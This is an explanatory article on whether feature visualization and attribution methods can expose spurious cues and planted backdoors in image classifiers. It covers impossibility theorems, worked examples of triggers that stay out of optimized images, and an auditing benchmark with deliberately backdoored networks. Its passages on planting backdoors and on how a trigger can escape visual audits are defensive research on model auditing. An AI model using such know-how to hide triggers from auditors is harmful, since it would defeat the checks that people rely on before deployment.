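# Spurious cues and whether feature visualization identifies the inputs that trigger a model's anomalous behaviour

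## What feature visualization shows and what an auditor needs to know

Feature visualization methods make images that strongly activate a chosen part of a neural network. Researchers study these images to learn what that part responds to, and some have proposed using the methods to audit networks, so that faulty ones are caught before anyone relies on them. An auditor specifically needs to know which inputs make the network behave abnormally.

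Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, describe an engineer who receives a trained network that detects knee arthritis from radiographs. A hospital is about to deploy it. The network bases its diagnosis on a hospital tag in the image instead of the bone, and nobody has told the engineer. She can run the network on any image and inspect all its weights, but she does not know what to look for, and her radiographs might not include one with the tag.

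The hypothetical engineer's problem also occurs in practice. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied chest radiographs from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so the hospital of origin was a strong clue to the diagnosis. They trained a separate network only to identify the hospital, and it was correct on more than 99.9% of test images from these two sites. Heatmaps showed that it had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient, which appears in the corner of the image. Most other regions of the image also revealed the hospital, so the network did not need the token.

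### Making an image from noise

A neural network computes its output in layers of units. A unit is either one neuron or one channel, which is a group of neurons that apply the same filter at every position in the image. Given an input image x, a unit produces a number called its activation, f(x). For a channel, this can be the average over all positions. The last layer of a classifier has one unit per class, and the unit's activation (the logit) measures the evidence for that class.

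Most feature visualization rests on activation maximization, the search for the input at which the activation is largest:

x* = argmax f(x)

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) describes the usual procedure. It starts with random noise, so it needs no photograph or radiograph. The gradient of the activation f with respect to the image gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that would raise the activation. Each update moves the image a small step η in that direction, x ← x + η ∂f/∂x, while the network's weights stay fixed. Zhu and Cangelosi repeat this 1,000 times. The search can stop at a local maximum, so it may miss the true maximum, and different starting noise can lead to a different picture.

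The choice of f also affects the image. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, maximized single neurons, channels, whole layers and class outputs. For classes, they got better images by maximizing the logit than by maximizing the final probability. A class's probability can rise because the evidence for every other class has fallen, so an image that maximizes it may contain little of the class itself.

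An unconstrained search produces an image full of fine noise that activates the unit very strongly but means nothing to a person. Olah and colleagues compare these images to optical illusions and relate them to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small engineered changes that fool a classifier. They do not claim to fully explain the noise, but part of the cause seems to be network operations that skip across the image or pool neighbouring values and so leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. The pixel array that maximises f tends to be very different from anything a camera would record.

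Researchers therefore restrict the search. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write the general form as

x* = argmax [ f(x) − λR(x) ]

where R is a regularizer, a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural, and λ sets its weight. No one has a formula for naturalness, so R is always a stand-in. A common one is total variation, which penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels. It removes noise, and it also removes real edges.

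A second remedy is to transform the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive the transformation accumulate. Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again. The third is to change the parameterization, the set of numbers that the search adjusts. These can be Fourier coefficients instead of pixels. The coefficients give the strengths and positions of the coarse and fine waves that add up to the picture, and each frequency is scaled to keep the fine waves from dominating. Olah and colleagues could not say whether this only speeds up the search or also leads it to different peaks. Fel and colleagues found that the fine noise came back on newer and deeper networks. Their method fixes the strength of every frequency at its average over a large set of natural images and lets the search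 change only the positions of the waves.

*SALVE* (2025) still starts from noise, penalizes total variation and large pixel values, and applies random transformations, but instead of a single neuron, it targets a feature that a second network has extracted from a layer.

Each of these restrictions is a prior, an assumption about what images look like, and the finished picture reflects the prior as well as the unit. This problem is clearest when the search runs inside a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images. The results look like photographs, but nobody can tell which parts came from the network under study and which from the generator. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) applies the method to a model that predicts brain activity, and avoids generators for this reason. Its optimized image produced a predicted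 response in a face-selective brain region about four times as strong as a photograph of a face did. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the pattern of activations that real reference images produce instead of maximizing the activation. In a user study, people found the resulting images easier to understand. But the method needs reference images, and for a class output these are images of that class.

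These choices would affect whether the hospital tag appears in an optimized image. A tag is small and has sharp edges and lettering, so a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels would suppress it more than soft grey bone. A generator trained on radiographs without tags would have trouble producing one, while a generator trained on tagged radiographs could produce one even for a unit that does not respond to tags. With reference images, the outcome would depend on whether the engineer's arthritis radiographs happen to carry the tag. An optimized image may still show the tag, but the engineer cannot conclude much from its presence or absence until she knows which prior was used to make the image.

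### Methods that start from an existing image

A caricature is a feature visualization made for one particular input. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, who credit the idea to Olah, define it as follows. Let f_ℓ(x) be the list of all activations in layer ℓ when the network processes the image x. The caricature of x is the image x′ that solves

caricature(x) = argmax over x′ of ⟨f_ℓ(x′), f_ℓ(x)⟩

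The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is the sum over all units of each unit's activation on x′ times its activation on x. Units that were inactive on x contribute nothing, and units that were strongly active on x have the most weight, so the search exaggerates whatever the layer represented in the original. In practice, the same regularizers and transformations apply. A caricature needs an input, so the engineer could hope to see the tag only in the caricature of a tagged radiograph, because an untagged one has no tag to exaggerate.

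The simplest alternative, which needs no optimization, is to run the network on a collection of images, rank them by f(x) and look at the highest-ranked ones. These images are real, and they can show variety that a single optimized image hides. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron whose optimized image suggested the tops of dogs' heads. Further images, optimized to differ from one another, suggested fur texture more generally. The dataset supported this, since the images that activated the neuron included a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

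Dataset images can show what a unit responds to only if the collection contains it. Features that occur together in the data also occur together in the top-ranked images, so if every tagged radiograph also shows arthritis, the engineer cannot tell from these images whether the unit responds to the tag or the arthritis. Olah and colleagues regard this as the main argument for optimization, which can separate what activates a unit from what merely occurs alongside it, because it can generate one without the other. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) adds a statistical problem. When strong activations are rare, most images that pass a cutoff barely pass it, so a small change in the cutoff can replace many of the examples and change what the feature appears to mean. The paper derives this mathematically and illustrates it on a two-dimensional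 toy distribution.

Feature attribution takes one input and one output and produces a map, often called a saliency map, of how much each part of the input contributed to the output. One basic version is the gradient of the class logit with respect to every pixel. Fel and colleagues contrast the "where" of attribution, which marks a location in a given picture, with the "what" of feature visualization, which illustrates what a unit responds to in general. Zech and colleagues found the metal token through attribution heatmaps, which could reveal it because it was in the pictures. Adebayo and colleagues similarly advise anyone who wants to confirm that a model relies on a visible cue to compute attributions on inputs that contain the cue, for the class that the cue predicts. To follow this advice, the person must already suspect the cue.

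### Failures that test accuracy misses

The hospital tag is a spurious cue, meaning an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. Adebayo and colleagues note that judging whether a connection is meaningful requires knowledge of the subject. Someone without that knowledge could not tell from the pixels alone that a bone spur is relevant to the task and a hospital tag is not.

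A backdoor has a similar effect, but someone plants it deliberately, typically by slipping altered images into the training data, so that a chosen pattern produces an output the network's users do not expect. A trigger is the input feature that sets off abnormal behaviour, whether someone planted it or the network picked it up by accident. Behaviour counts as abnormal by comparison with reference models, which are networks trained in the normal way. There are usually several reference models, trained from different random starting points, because even normal networks differ somewhat from one another.

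Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on held-out test images from the same source as the training images. If the cue also predicts the label in the test images, relying on it raises that accuracy. Zech and colleagues measured performance with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case receives a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). Their network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from those hospitals and 0.815 on images from a third hospital system in Indiana. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without looking at the radiograph, gave 0.861 on the images from the original two hospitals.

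They then built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. With equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on the two training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, its score rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that set contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the direction of the change is clear.

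With a backdoor, the test fails for the opposite reason. The trigger is absent from the test images, so the planted behaviour never appears. The backdoored networks that Denain and Steinhardt trained lost at most one percentage point of accuracy on ordinary images, but their accuracy was close to zero on images that contained the trigger. Test images from elsewhere can help with a spurious cue, as Indiana's did, if the auditor can get them, but a lower score is only evidence that something is wrong and does not identify a tag as the cause.

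### Detection, localization and discovery

An auditor might claim to have "found" the problem in the arthritis network in three senses, and these call for different evidence.

Detection means recognizing that the model is anomalous, possibly without knowing why. The engineer compares its visualizations with those of reference models, finds them unusually far apart, and concludes that the model differs from the others.

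Localization means identifying which of the available inputs the model treats anomalously. Suppose the engineer has a folder of radiographs, some tagged and some not. A method localizes the problem if it gives the tagged ones higher anomaly scores. AUROC can measure this too, here as the probability that a random abnormal input scores higher than a random normal one. The engineer still has to work out what the flagged images have in common, which can be difficult. In the Mount Sinai data, a network could perfectly separate emergency department radiographs from those of the inpatient wards. The emergency department images had an inverted colour scheme and distinctive text, but Zech and colleagues noticed these features only after going through images by hand.

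Discovery means finding the trigger when the auditor knows of no available input that contains it. The engineer's folder may be empty or hold only untagged radiographs, so she has to think of the tag herself.

Once an auditor has a candidate cue, she can test it directly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes a test in which researchers swapped the left and right side markers between a COVID-19-positive and a COVID-19-negative chest radiograph. Inserting a marker more common among positive images raised the predicted odds of disease, and the reverse swap lowered them, both by more than swapping random patches of the same size did. An experiment like this can settle whether a cue drives the output, but someone has to think of the cue first.

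Caricatures, dataset images and attribution all work on inputs that the auditor supplies, so they are little help in discovering the tag if none of those inputs is a tagged radiograph. Activation maximization is appealing for auditing largely because it starts from noise and could in principle produce an image of a tag that the engineer has never seen.

Whether it works depends on how much can be inferred about other inputs from the strongest one. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) argue in *Don't trust your eyes* that if a feature visualization helps a person understand a unit, it should help her predict f(x) for a new input x, either exactly, within some margin of error, or at least as nearer to the unit's maximum or its minimum. The engineer needs more than that, because the diagnosis depends on many units together and she wants to find all the radiographs on which it differs from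 what reference models would give, whereas x* is a single image. She would like to infer which inputs cause the abnormal output from what a unit responds to. If the optimized image for "arthritis" shows only bone, she would like to conclude that no tag can change the diagnosis, and if it shows something like lettering, that tagged radiographs will change it.

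## Why the strongest input need not reveal the trigger

Knowing where a function is largest reveals little about its values elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues used this observation to prove theorems about feature visualization that are directly relevant to the arthritis engineer's problem.

Their set-up gives her more than a real search would. An image is a point x in [0,1]^d, where d is the number of pixel values, and a unit is a function f that assigns each image an activation between 0 and 1. The visualization returns four items:

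Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

These are the images with the lowest and highest activation, along with their activations. The images and values are exact, whereas a real search can stop at a local maximum.

The engineer then needs a rule D, which Geirhos and colleagues call a decoder, to predict f(x) for every other image from the four items. The theorems allow any rule, including a formula or her own judgement. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) sets a similar standard for verbal descriptions of neurons, which should let the reader distinguish inputs that cause high activation from those that do not.

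### What the maximum and minimum guarantee

The engineer can always make one safe prediction. If she guesses the halfway value, (f_min + f_max)/2, for every image, she is never off by more than half the range. This is Proposition 1:

|f(x) − D(x)| ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2 for every x

Her guess uses the two activations but neither of the pictures. Theorem 1 shows that the pictures cannot guarantee anything better. For every unit f and every decoder D, there is another unit f′ with the same visualization, Φ(f′) = Φ(f), such that

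|f′(x) − D(x)| ≥ (f_max − f_min)/2 for at least one x

Two functions are enough for the proof. Suppose the input is a single number x, and each function has its minimum of 0 at x = 0 and its maximum of 1 at x = 1. The first function stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises linearly to 1. The second rises linearly from the start, reaches 1 at x = 0.5 and stays there. Both fit the same four items (the two inputs and their two values), but at x = 0.5 the first gives 0 and the second gives 1. Whatever the engineer predicts at that point, she will be off by at least 0.5 for one of them.

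Theorem 2 concerns an easier task, telling whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The same pair of functions shows that a decoder can fail at this too. For every decoder and every unit that is not constant, there is a unit with the same visualization for which the decoder gives the wrong answer on at least one image.

Both theorems concern the error on the worst image. Geirhos and colleagues state that similar results hold for average error, but with constants that depend on the number of input dimensions. An image can have tens of thousands of dimensions, so the guaranteed average error could be much smaller.

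The engineer might do better if she knew something about f in advance. Geirhos and colleagues analyzed ten levels of prior knowledge. In the table, "no" means that nearly every function in the class has a misleading partner in the same class, and "yes" means that she can recover f everywhere. For affine functions of several inputs, she can recover only some functions.

| What the engineer knows about f | Can she predict f(x), exactly or approximately? | Can she tell whether f(x) is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
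|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a black box) | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a network trained to minimize expected error | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit L (L-Lipschitz) | No | Only for small L |
| It consists of affine pieces | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls (monotonic) | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No |
| It is affine, with several inputs | No | No |
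| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

Geirhos and colleagues show that training does not, in principle, exclude misleading functions. They count a network as trained if it has the lowest expected error on some distribution of images and labels. For each misleading function f, they construct such a distribution by drawing inputs uniformly and giving each input x the label 1 with probability f(x). The result is weaker than it looks, because these data are nothing like radiographs and the proof does not involve gradient descent, the procedure used to find a real network's weights.

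A limit on the slope helps only if it is tight. Suppose again that f rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. If the engineer knows that the slope never exceeds 1, f must be the straight line. If she knows only that it never exceeds 2, both functions from the proof remain possible. Convexity narrows the possibilities, because the graph of a convex function never rises above the straight line between two of its points. This reduces the error that she cannot rule out from half the range to a quarter.

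The strongest and weakest inputs may not identify a function even if it is affine, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. For inputs between 0 and 1, the functions x₁ and 1 − x₂ both have a minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and a maximum of 1 at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first gives 1 and the second gives 0. If there is only one input variable, the minimum and maximum points do determine the function, because it is a line. A regularizer can help when there are more. If the search penalizes the squared size of the input instead of capping each pixel, the best image for an affine function is proportional to its weights, so the engineer can recover them.

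### A worked example with an object and a cue

Suppose every image has just two properties, the strength s of the object and the strength c of a cue, both from 0 to 1. For the arthritis network, s could be the visible damage to the joint and c the prominence of the hospital tag. Compare these two functions:

f₁(s, c) = s

f₂(s, c) = max(s, 0.9c)

f₁ depends only on the joint. f₂ depends on the joint or the tag, whichever is stronger, with the tag slightly discounted. Both have a maximum of 1 at (1, 0) and a minimum of 0 at (0, 0), so both can return a damaged joint without a tag as the strongest image and a healthy joint without a tag as the weakest. For a healthy joint with a tag, (0, 1), f₁ gives 0 and f₂ gives 0.9.

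The engineer cannot tell from the pictures alone which function she has. Her safest prediction for the tagged healthy joint is 0.45, which is off by 0.45 whichever function it is. The two functions give different outputs whenever 0.9c > s, which is true for 45% of all combinations of s and c. For 22% of all combinations, one output is above 0.5 and the other is below it.

Both functions also reach 1 at (1, 1), so a search on f₁ could return a picture with a tag that has no effect. Subtracting 0.01c from each function makes (1, 0) its only maximum, but the tag still affects the two functions differently.

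A small network can compute f₂. The usual building block is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. *Representing Piecewise Linear Functions by Functions with Small Arity* (2023) uses the identity max(x, y) = x + max(y − x, 0), which gives

f₂ = s + ReLU(0.9c − s)

If 0.9c is larger than s, the ReLU adds the difference and the sum is 0.9c. Otherwise it adds nothing and the sum is s. Since s is never negative, s = ReLU(s), so one hidden layer with two ReLUs is enough to compute the sum once earlier layers have computed s and c from the pixels.

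*Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (2016) proves that ReLU networks can represent every continuous piecewise linear function exactly. *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026) shows that two hidden layers suffice for up to 11 inputs. Ordinary architectures can therefore represent the misleading functions, but this does not mean training is likely to find them.

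An actual search on f₂ can reveal more than the exact maximum would. If the starting noise corresponds to s = 0.1 and c = 0.5, f₂ is 0.45 and only c affects it, so following the gradient increases the cue. The search ends at c = 1, with an activation of 0.9 and a picture of the tag. If starting points are spread evenly over all combinations of s and c, 45% of runs end this way.

A researcher who keeps only the run with the highest activation discards these pictures, because the other runs reach an activation of 1. Bladon and Bent recommend inspecting all the runs, but for a different reason. Among their five runs for a face-selective brain region, the run with the highest activation did not produce the clearest face.

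Repeated runs help less if the cue must be almost complete before the unit responds. Suppose we replace 0.9c in f₂ with ReLU(10c − 9.1), which is also 0.9 at c = 1 but is 0 until c reaches 0.91. Then only 4% of the starting points lead to the cue. From the rest, the search climbs towards the object and produces a picture without any trace of the tag.

### How a trigger can stay out of the picture

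In f₂, the cue stays hidden because it is a weaker alternative to the object. The example proves that this is possible. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) observed something similar in a small network they trained to classify white shapes on a black background as squares, ovals or hearts. In about 60% of the training images, the shape's position also indicated its class, with squares on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right.

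The six test images that most strongly activated the "square" output were all large squares, and their positions did not reflect the bias. O'Mahony and colleagues also randomly sampled six images with an output near zero. Three showed other shapes on the left, which have the cue but not the object. This illustration is small and uses dataset images instead of optimized ones.

*DiG-IN* (2023) describes cues that can trigger a prediction without the object in classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For example, sand in an image without a crab can be enough to trigger the prediction "fiddler crab". As in f₂, the cue needs no object, but the example does not show that the cue is weaker than the object or that a visualization would miss it.

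A trigger may also need a second feature to work. For example, the tag might change the diagnosis only on images from a portable scanner. If p is the strength of the scanner's characteristic look, the response could be min(c, p), which is 0 unless both features are present. The picture can miss this combination, just as it can miss a single cue, when another object causes a stronger response. If the combination is the strongest cause, the picture shows both features but not how they combine. For example, min(c, p), max(c, p), c and (c + p)/2 all equal 1 when c and p are both 1, and 0 when both are 0. With the tag alone (c = 1, p = 0), they equal 0, 1, 1 and 0.5.

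Geirhos and colleagues raise the case of a unit that responds to grass, but whose visualization shows cows on grass because every cow in the training data stands on grass. The arithmetic proves that a picture cannot show whether a unit responds to grass, to cows, or only to the two together. It does not establish how often networks learn triggers that work only in combination.

If the network spreads a cue over many units, inspecting them one at a time can miss it. Suppose a class output is the sum of 100 units. Each unit has its own feature, which can activate it up to 1, while the tag activates it only to 0.05. The unit's activation is the larger of the two. The image optimized for each unit therefore shows that unit's own feature. But on an image with none of these features, the tag adds 5 to the output, as much as five fully active units.

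This possibility again follows from simple arithmetic, but how networks store concepts is less certain. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) adopts the common assumption that they encode concepts as weighted combinations of neurons, since there are typically more concepts than neurons. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) found a case that fits this assumption, in which one combination of neurons picked out a group of training images labelled "lumbermill" that showed no particular features of a lumbermill. This group did not appear among the top images of the five neurons that an earlier method had selected for the class.

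Visualizing the right combination would avoid this problem, but Olah and colleagues write in *Feature Visualization* that researchers have almost no idea how to choose meaningful combinations. An auditor can visualize the class output instead, but that output might behave like f₂.

A regularizer can hide a cue even when the cue is the strongest cause. Suppose the object alone produces an activation of 0.9 and the cue alone produces 1. With a penalty R of weight λ, the search prefers the object if

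0.9 − λR(object) > 1 − λR(cue)

or equivalently if λ[R(cue) − R(object)] > 0.1. With a total variation penalty, the tag's sharp edges could easily tip the balance. The inequality proves that suppression is possible, but it is conjecture that common regularizers hide the triggers that auditors care about.

The cue might also be in the picture without anyone recognizing it. *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* (2026) argues that networks keep some sensitivity to any pattern that predicts the label in training, including high-frequency patterns, which people may find hard to see. It presents this as one contributing factor under specific assumptions. The pneumonia study shows why this is a practical concern, since the hospital signal was spread across most of the radiograph and may have no obvious name. The theorems cannot establish whether people would miss a particular cue, because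 that depends on people as well as networks.

### Whether trained networks are better behaved

The main objection to the theorems is that they describe worst cases. Every f has a misleading partner f′, but f′ matters only if someone builds it on purpose or training on real data produces it.

Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that their counterexamples are simple and belong to large families of similar functions, so the argument does not depend on convoluted functions that training would never find. How often training finds functions like their counterexamples is an open problem. To solve it, researchers would need to know much more about which functions networks learn from realistic data.

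In some experiments, people have also predicted activations from visualizations better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction, because a person's way of reading the pictures can work for one unit and fail for its misleading partner. This is logically correct, but it matters in practice only if training produces such partners.

However, an auditor cares more about networks that have learned a spurious cue than about typical networks. If the cue can produce the output without the object, such a network resembles f₂ in that respect. Even if visualizations were reliable for 99% of ordinary units, the auditor would still need to know how often they reveal a spurious cue when there is one.

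Geirhos and colleagues tested one prediction of their theory, that simpler units should be easier to interpret. They used 84 units of Inception-V1, an image classifier, for which earlier experiments had measured how well people could tell strongly activating images from weakly activating ones. They took the 20 photographs that activated each unit most, optimized them further, and measured how much the gradient changed direction from step to step.

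Units with straighter paths tended to be easier to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between turning angle and interpretability score. But this held only for the first few steps, and the path's distance from a straight line showed no relationship to the score (0.02). The researchers describe this evidence as very preliminary.

Researchers often match a neuron to a concept by measuring its responses to a probing dataset, and *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) bounds how far the measured match can be from the true one. This guarantee is about the average case, and a concept that matches well on average can still miss a trigger. If one radiograph in 1,000 has a tag, f₁ and f₂ agree on at least 99.9% of radiographs. "Joint damage" therefore describes f₂ very well on average, but it fails for the tagged healthy joints that the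 engineer needs to find.

### Using several images instead of one

Practitioners can make several pictures of what activates a unit. When Olah and colleagues optimized for images that differ from one another, one neuron yielded cats, foxes and cars. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune group training images into clusters and make a separate visualization for each, including ten for the "bell pepper" output unit. If tagged healthy joints formed one of the clusters, this method might reveal the tag.

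Clustering needs images that contain the cue, which the engineer may not have. Rewarding differences between the generated images doesn't need such images, but it doesn't direct the search towards the cue either, and Olah and colleagues found that it can introduce unrelated details such as eyes.

Dataset images help if the engineer looks beyond the highest-ranked ones. For f₂, a healthy joint with a tag scores at most 0.9, so it ranks below every radiograph with s above 0.9. In a large collection, thousands of clear cases of arthritis could rank above it.

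O'Mahony and colleagues studied a network trained to recognize blonde hair in photographs of celebrities. They collected images for which the output was near zero, in the middle of its range, then grouped them into three clusters and inspected these by hand. One cluster consisted of blonde people with masculine features, who made up about 1% of the training data. From this they inferred that the network associated blonde hair with feminine features. The method works without labels for the cue, but it needs images that break the usual pattern.

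Zhou and colleagues propose sampling many images instead of searching for a peak. They weight each image x by p(x)·exp(βf(x)), where p(x) is its probability as a natural image, f(x) is the unit's activation, and β controls how strongly activation affects the weight. In the example, with β = 5 and equally natural images, an image of the cue alone gets e^(−0.5), or about 61%, of the weight of an image of the object alone. Sampling would therefore have a good chance of revealing a cue that is absent from the exact maximum. But an image with p(x) = 0 is never sampled, however strongly the unit responds to it, so this method could miss a planted trigger that doesn't resemble anything in natural images.

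None of these methods restores a general guarantee. Geirhos and colleagues note that two simple functions can share the same five or ten peaks and still differ near those peaks. A known limit on the slope would let each image rule out some functions, but the number of images needed grows quickly with the number of inputs. Suppose the limit is tight enough that one image settles the activation over half the range of each input. Covering every combination of input values then takes two images for one input, four for two inputs and 2^100, or about 10^30, for 100 inputs.

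The theorems therefore do not establish how often a visualization fails to show a cue that a network has learned, or how often several images would show it. They also do not establish whether comparing a suspect network with a normal reference model helps. The comparison might reveal nothing, since f₁ and f₂ can produce identical pictures. But real networks that have learned a cue may differ from normal ones in many other ways, and some of these differences could appear in the pictures even if the cue does not.

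## Comparing normal models with deliberately anomalous ones

To measure how often a visualization misses something a network has learned, researchers need networks with known faults. They can plant faults in a network and then check whether an audit method finds them, a procedure called counterauditing.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) made this comparison for feature attribution in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. They placed every bird in a training set on a sky background and every dog on a bamboo forest background, then trained a small network to tell birds from dogs. On test images that showed only sky or bamboo, the network predicted the animal paired with that background 97% of the time, which confirmed that it had learned the planted cue.

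In a second experiment, they flipped the labels of 10% of the training images. They compared attribution maps for mislabelled images with maps for the same images from a network that had learned the correct labels. The paired maps looked much the same, scoring between 0.73 and 0.99 across all the attribution methods on a standard similarity measure where identical maps score 1.

Denain and Steinhardt based a more general test on this kind of comparison between a faulty network and a sound one. A method that reflects how a network behaves should produce different visualizations for an anomalous network than for normal ones.

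### Twelve normal networks and 24 anomalous ones

The study, which appeared in 2022 and was revised in 2023, uses ImageNet classifiers. Twelve are reference models, all normally trained ResNet-50 networks (a common 50-layer design). Another 24 are deliberately anomalous.

The anomalies range from stark to subtle. Some networks have a stark anomaly, either a shape bias, which makes them rely on the outlines of objects more than normal networks do, or adversarial training, which makes them harder to fool by training them on images altered to fool them. Neither is necessarily a fault, and a developer might want both. The subtle anomalies come from leaving certain classes out of the training data or blurring people's faces in the training photographs.

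The backdoored networks and the spurious-cue networks are the closest to the arthritis case, because a specific feature of the input triggers their abnormal behaviour. Denain and Steinhardt planted the spurious cue by overlaying the number of the correct class on training images. Depending on the network, the number appeared on 10%, 30%, 50% or 100% of the images in each training batch, the small group of images a network processes before each weight update.

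Wherever the number appears, it predicts the label perfectly. If 10% of the training images have a number, the network still has to recognize objects to classify the rest, but if all of them do, it can classify every training image correctly by reading the number and ignoring the photograph. Unlike a hospital tag, which is the same object in every image that has it, the overlay is a different number for each class, so the network has to learn to read it.

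Denain and Steinhardt tested five methods on these networks: caricatures, which they computed at several layers, and four kinds of feature attribution. One of the four is Integrated Gradients, which compares the image x with a baseline image b, such as a black square. It moves from b to x in small steps, adds up the gradients of the class output S along the way, and multiplies each pixel's total by how much that pixel changed:

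IG_i = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(b + α(x − b))/∂x_i dα

A pixel gets a large value if it differs from the baseline and the output was sensitive to it along the path.

### The anomaly score

For an input image x, each method produces one picture per network. Let v(x) be the picture from the network under audit, and v₁(x) to v₁₂(x) the pictures from the reference models. If d measures the visual distance between two pictures, the anomaly score is

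A(x) = [mean of d(v(x), v_i(x)) over the reference models] / [mean of d(v_i(x), v_j(x)) over pairs of reference models]

With twelve reference models, the numerator averages 12 distances and the denominator averages 66.

Suppose the reference pictures are 0.20 apart on average. If the audited network's picture is 0.21 from them on average, its score is 0.21/0.20 = 1.05, which is unremarkable, because the network differs from the normal ones about as much as they differ from one another. If its picture is 0.40 away, its score is 0.40/0.20 = 2, so it is twice as far from the normal networks as they are from each other. (These numbers are invented.)

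The denominator corrects for images on which normal networks already differ. For example, a distance of 0.40 would be unremarkable if the image's reference pictures were also 0.40 apart.

Each score belongs to one image and one network, so an auditor can use the same scores for both detection and localization. She compares scores between networks for detection, and between images on the same network for localization. Denain and Steinhardt released separate images for the two tasks: 50 images sampled from ImageNet for detection and, for localization, a set of normal and abnormal images for each anomalous network.

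To decide how high a score must be to count as abnormal, an auditor needs to know what scores normal networks get. If she scores a reference model against all twelve reference models, including itself, one of the twelve distances is zero. With the numbers above, this lowers its average distance from 0.20 to about 0.18 and its score from 1 to about 0.92. A new normal network outside the reference set would still score about 1, so it would look slightly abnormal by comparison. Denain and Steinhardt do not say whether they compare each reference model with itself.

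### Measuring the distance between two pictures

The distance d is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola et al., 2018) introduced to approximate human judgments of similarity. Comparing images pixel by pixel approximates these judgments poorly. For example, blurring an image changes its pixel values little but makes it look very different.

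LPIPS passes both pictures through a separate network that has already learned to process images. At each position in a layer, this network produces a list of activations, one per channel, and LPIPS rescales the list to length 1. It then subtracts one picture's list from the other's, weights each channel and adds up the squares:

d(a, b) = Σ_ℓ (1/N_ℓ) Σ_p ‖w_ℓ ⊙ (â_ℓp − b̂_ℓp)‖²

Here ℓ indexes the layers, p indexes the N_ℓ positions in layer ℓ, â and b̂ are the rescaled lists, and w_ℓ contains the channel weights.

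For example, a single layer might have two channels, both with a weight of 1. If one picture gives the activations (3, 4) at some position and the other gives (4, 3), rescaling turns them into (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The squared differences add up to 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08.

LPIPS then averages over positions, which could be a problem for an auditor looking for a small cue. Suppose the layer has 100 positions and the two pictures differ at only one of them, where a hospital tag appears. If the difference there is 0.08, the average is 0.08/100 = 0.0008. A faint texture change with a difference of 0.008 at every position has an average of 0.008, ten times as much, although a person might notice the tag at once and overlook the texture.

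Zhang and colleagues collected their human judgments by showing people a 64-by-64-pixel patch of an image with two distorted versions and asking which was closer to the original. The distortions included noise, blur, shifts, compression and the output of image-processing networks. People spent about three seconds on each judgment.

The researchers compared three networks as the basis for the distance. Before they adjusted the channel weights, AlexNet matched 68.9% of the human judgments, SqueezeNet 68.6% and VGG 67.0%. Three older measures matched about 63%. People agreed with one another 73.9% of the time on average across all the test sets. For example, if four out of five people prefer the same version, a randomly chosen person agrees with another 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time.

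LPIPS is therefore quite close to human agreement on this task. But Zhang and colleagues chose small patches partly to keep judgments focused on low-level similarity, without the influence of what the image depicts. An auditor would want to know what the image seems to depict, such as a digit in a caricature. Zhang and colleagues did not ask participants about caricatures or attribution maps.

### Which networks the methods flagged

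Existing methods could detect stark anomalies, such as a shape bias or adversarial training, but did much worse on the others. For each kind of network, the table gives the share flagged by caricatures and by Integrated Gradients in Denain and Steinhardt's main results.

| Anomaly | Flagged by caricatures | Flagged by Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 100% | 17% |
| Spurious cue | 25% | 100% |
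| Missing classes | 0% | 0% |
| Blurred faces | 0% | 0% |

The other three attribution methods did not flag any networks with missing classes or blurred faces either. The percentages for backdoors and spurious cues are rough because the 24 anomalous networks are divided among all the kinds of anomaly, including the stark ones.

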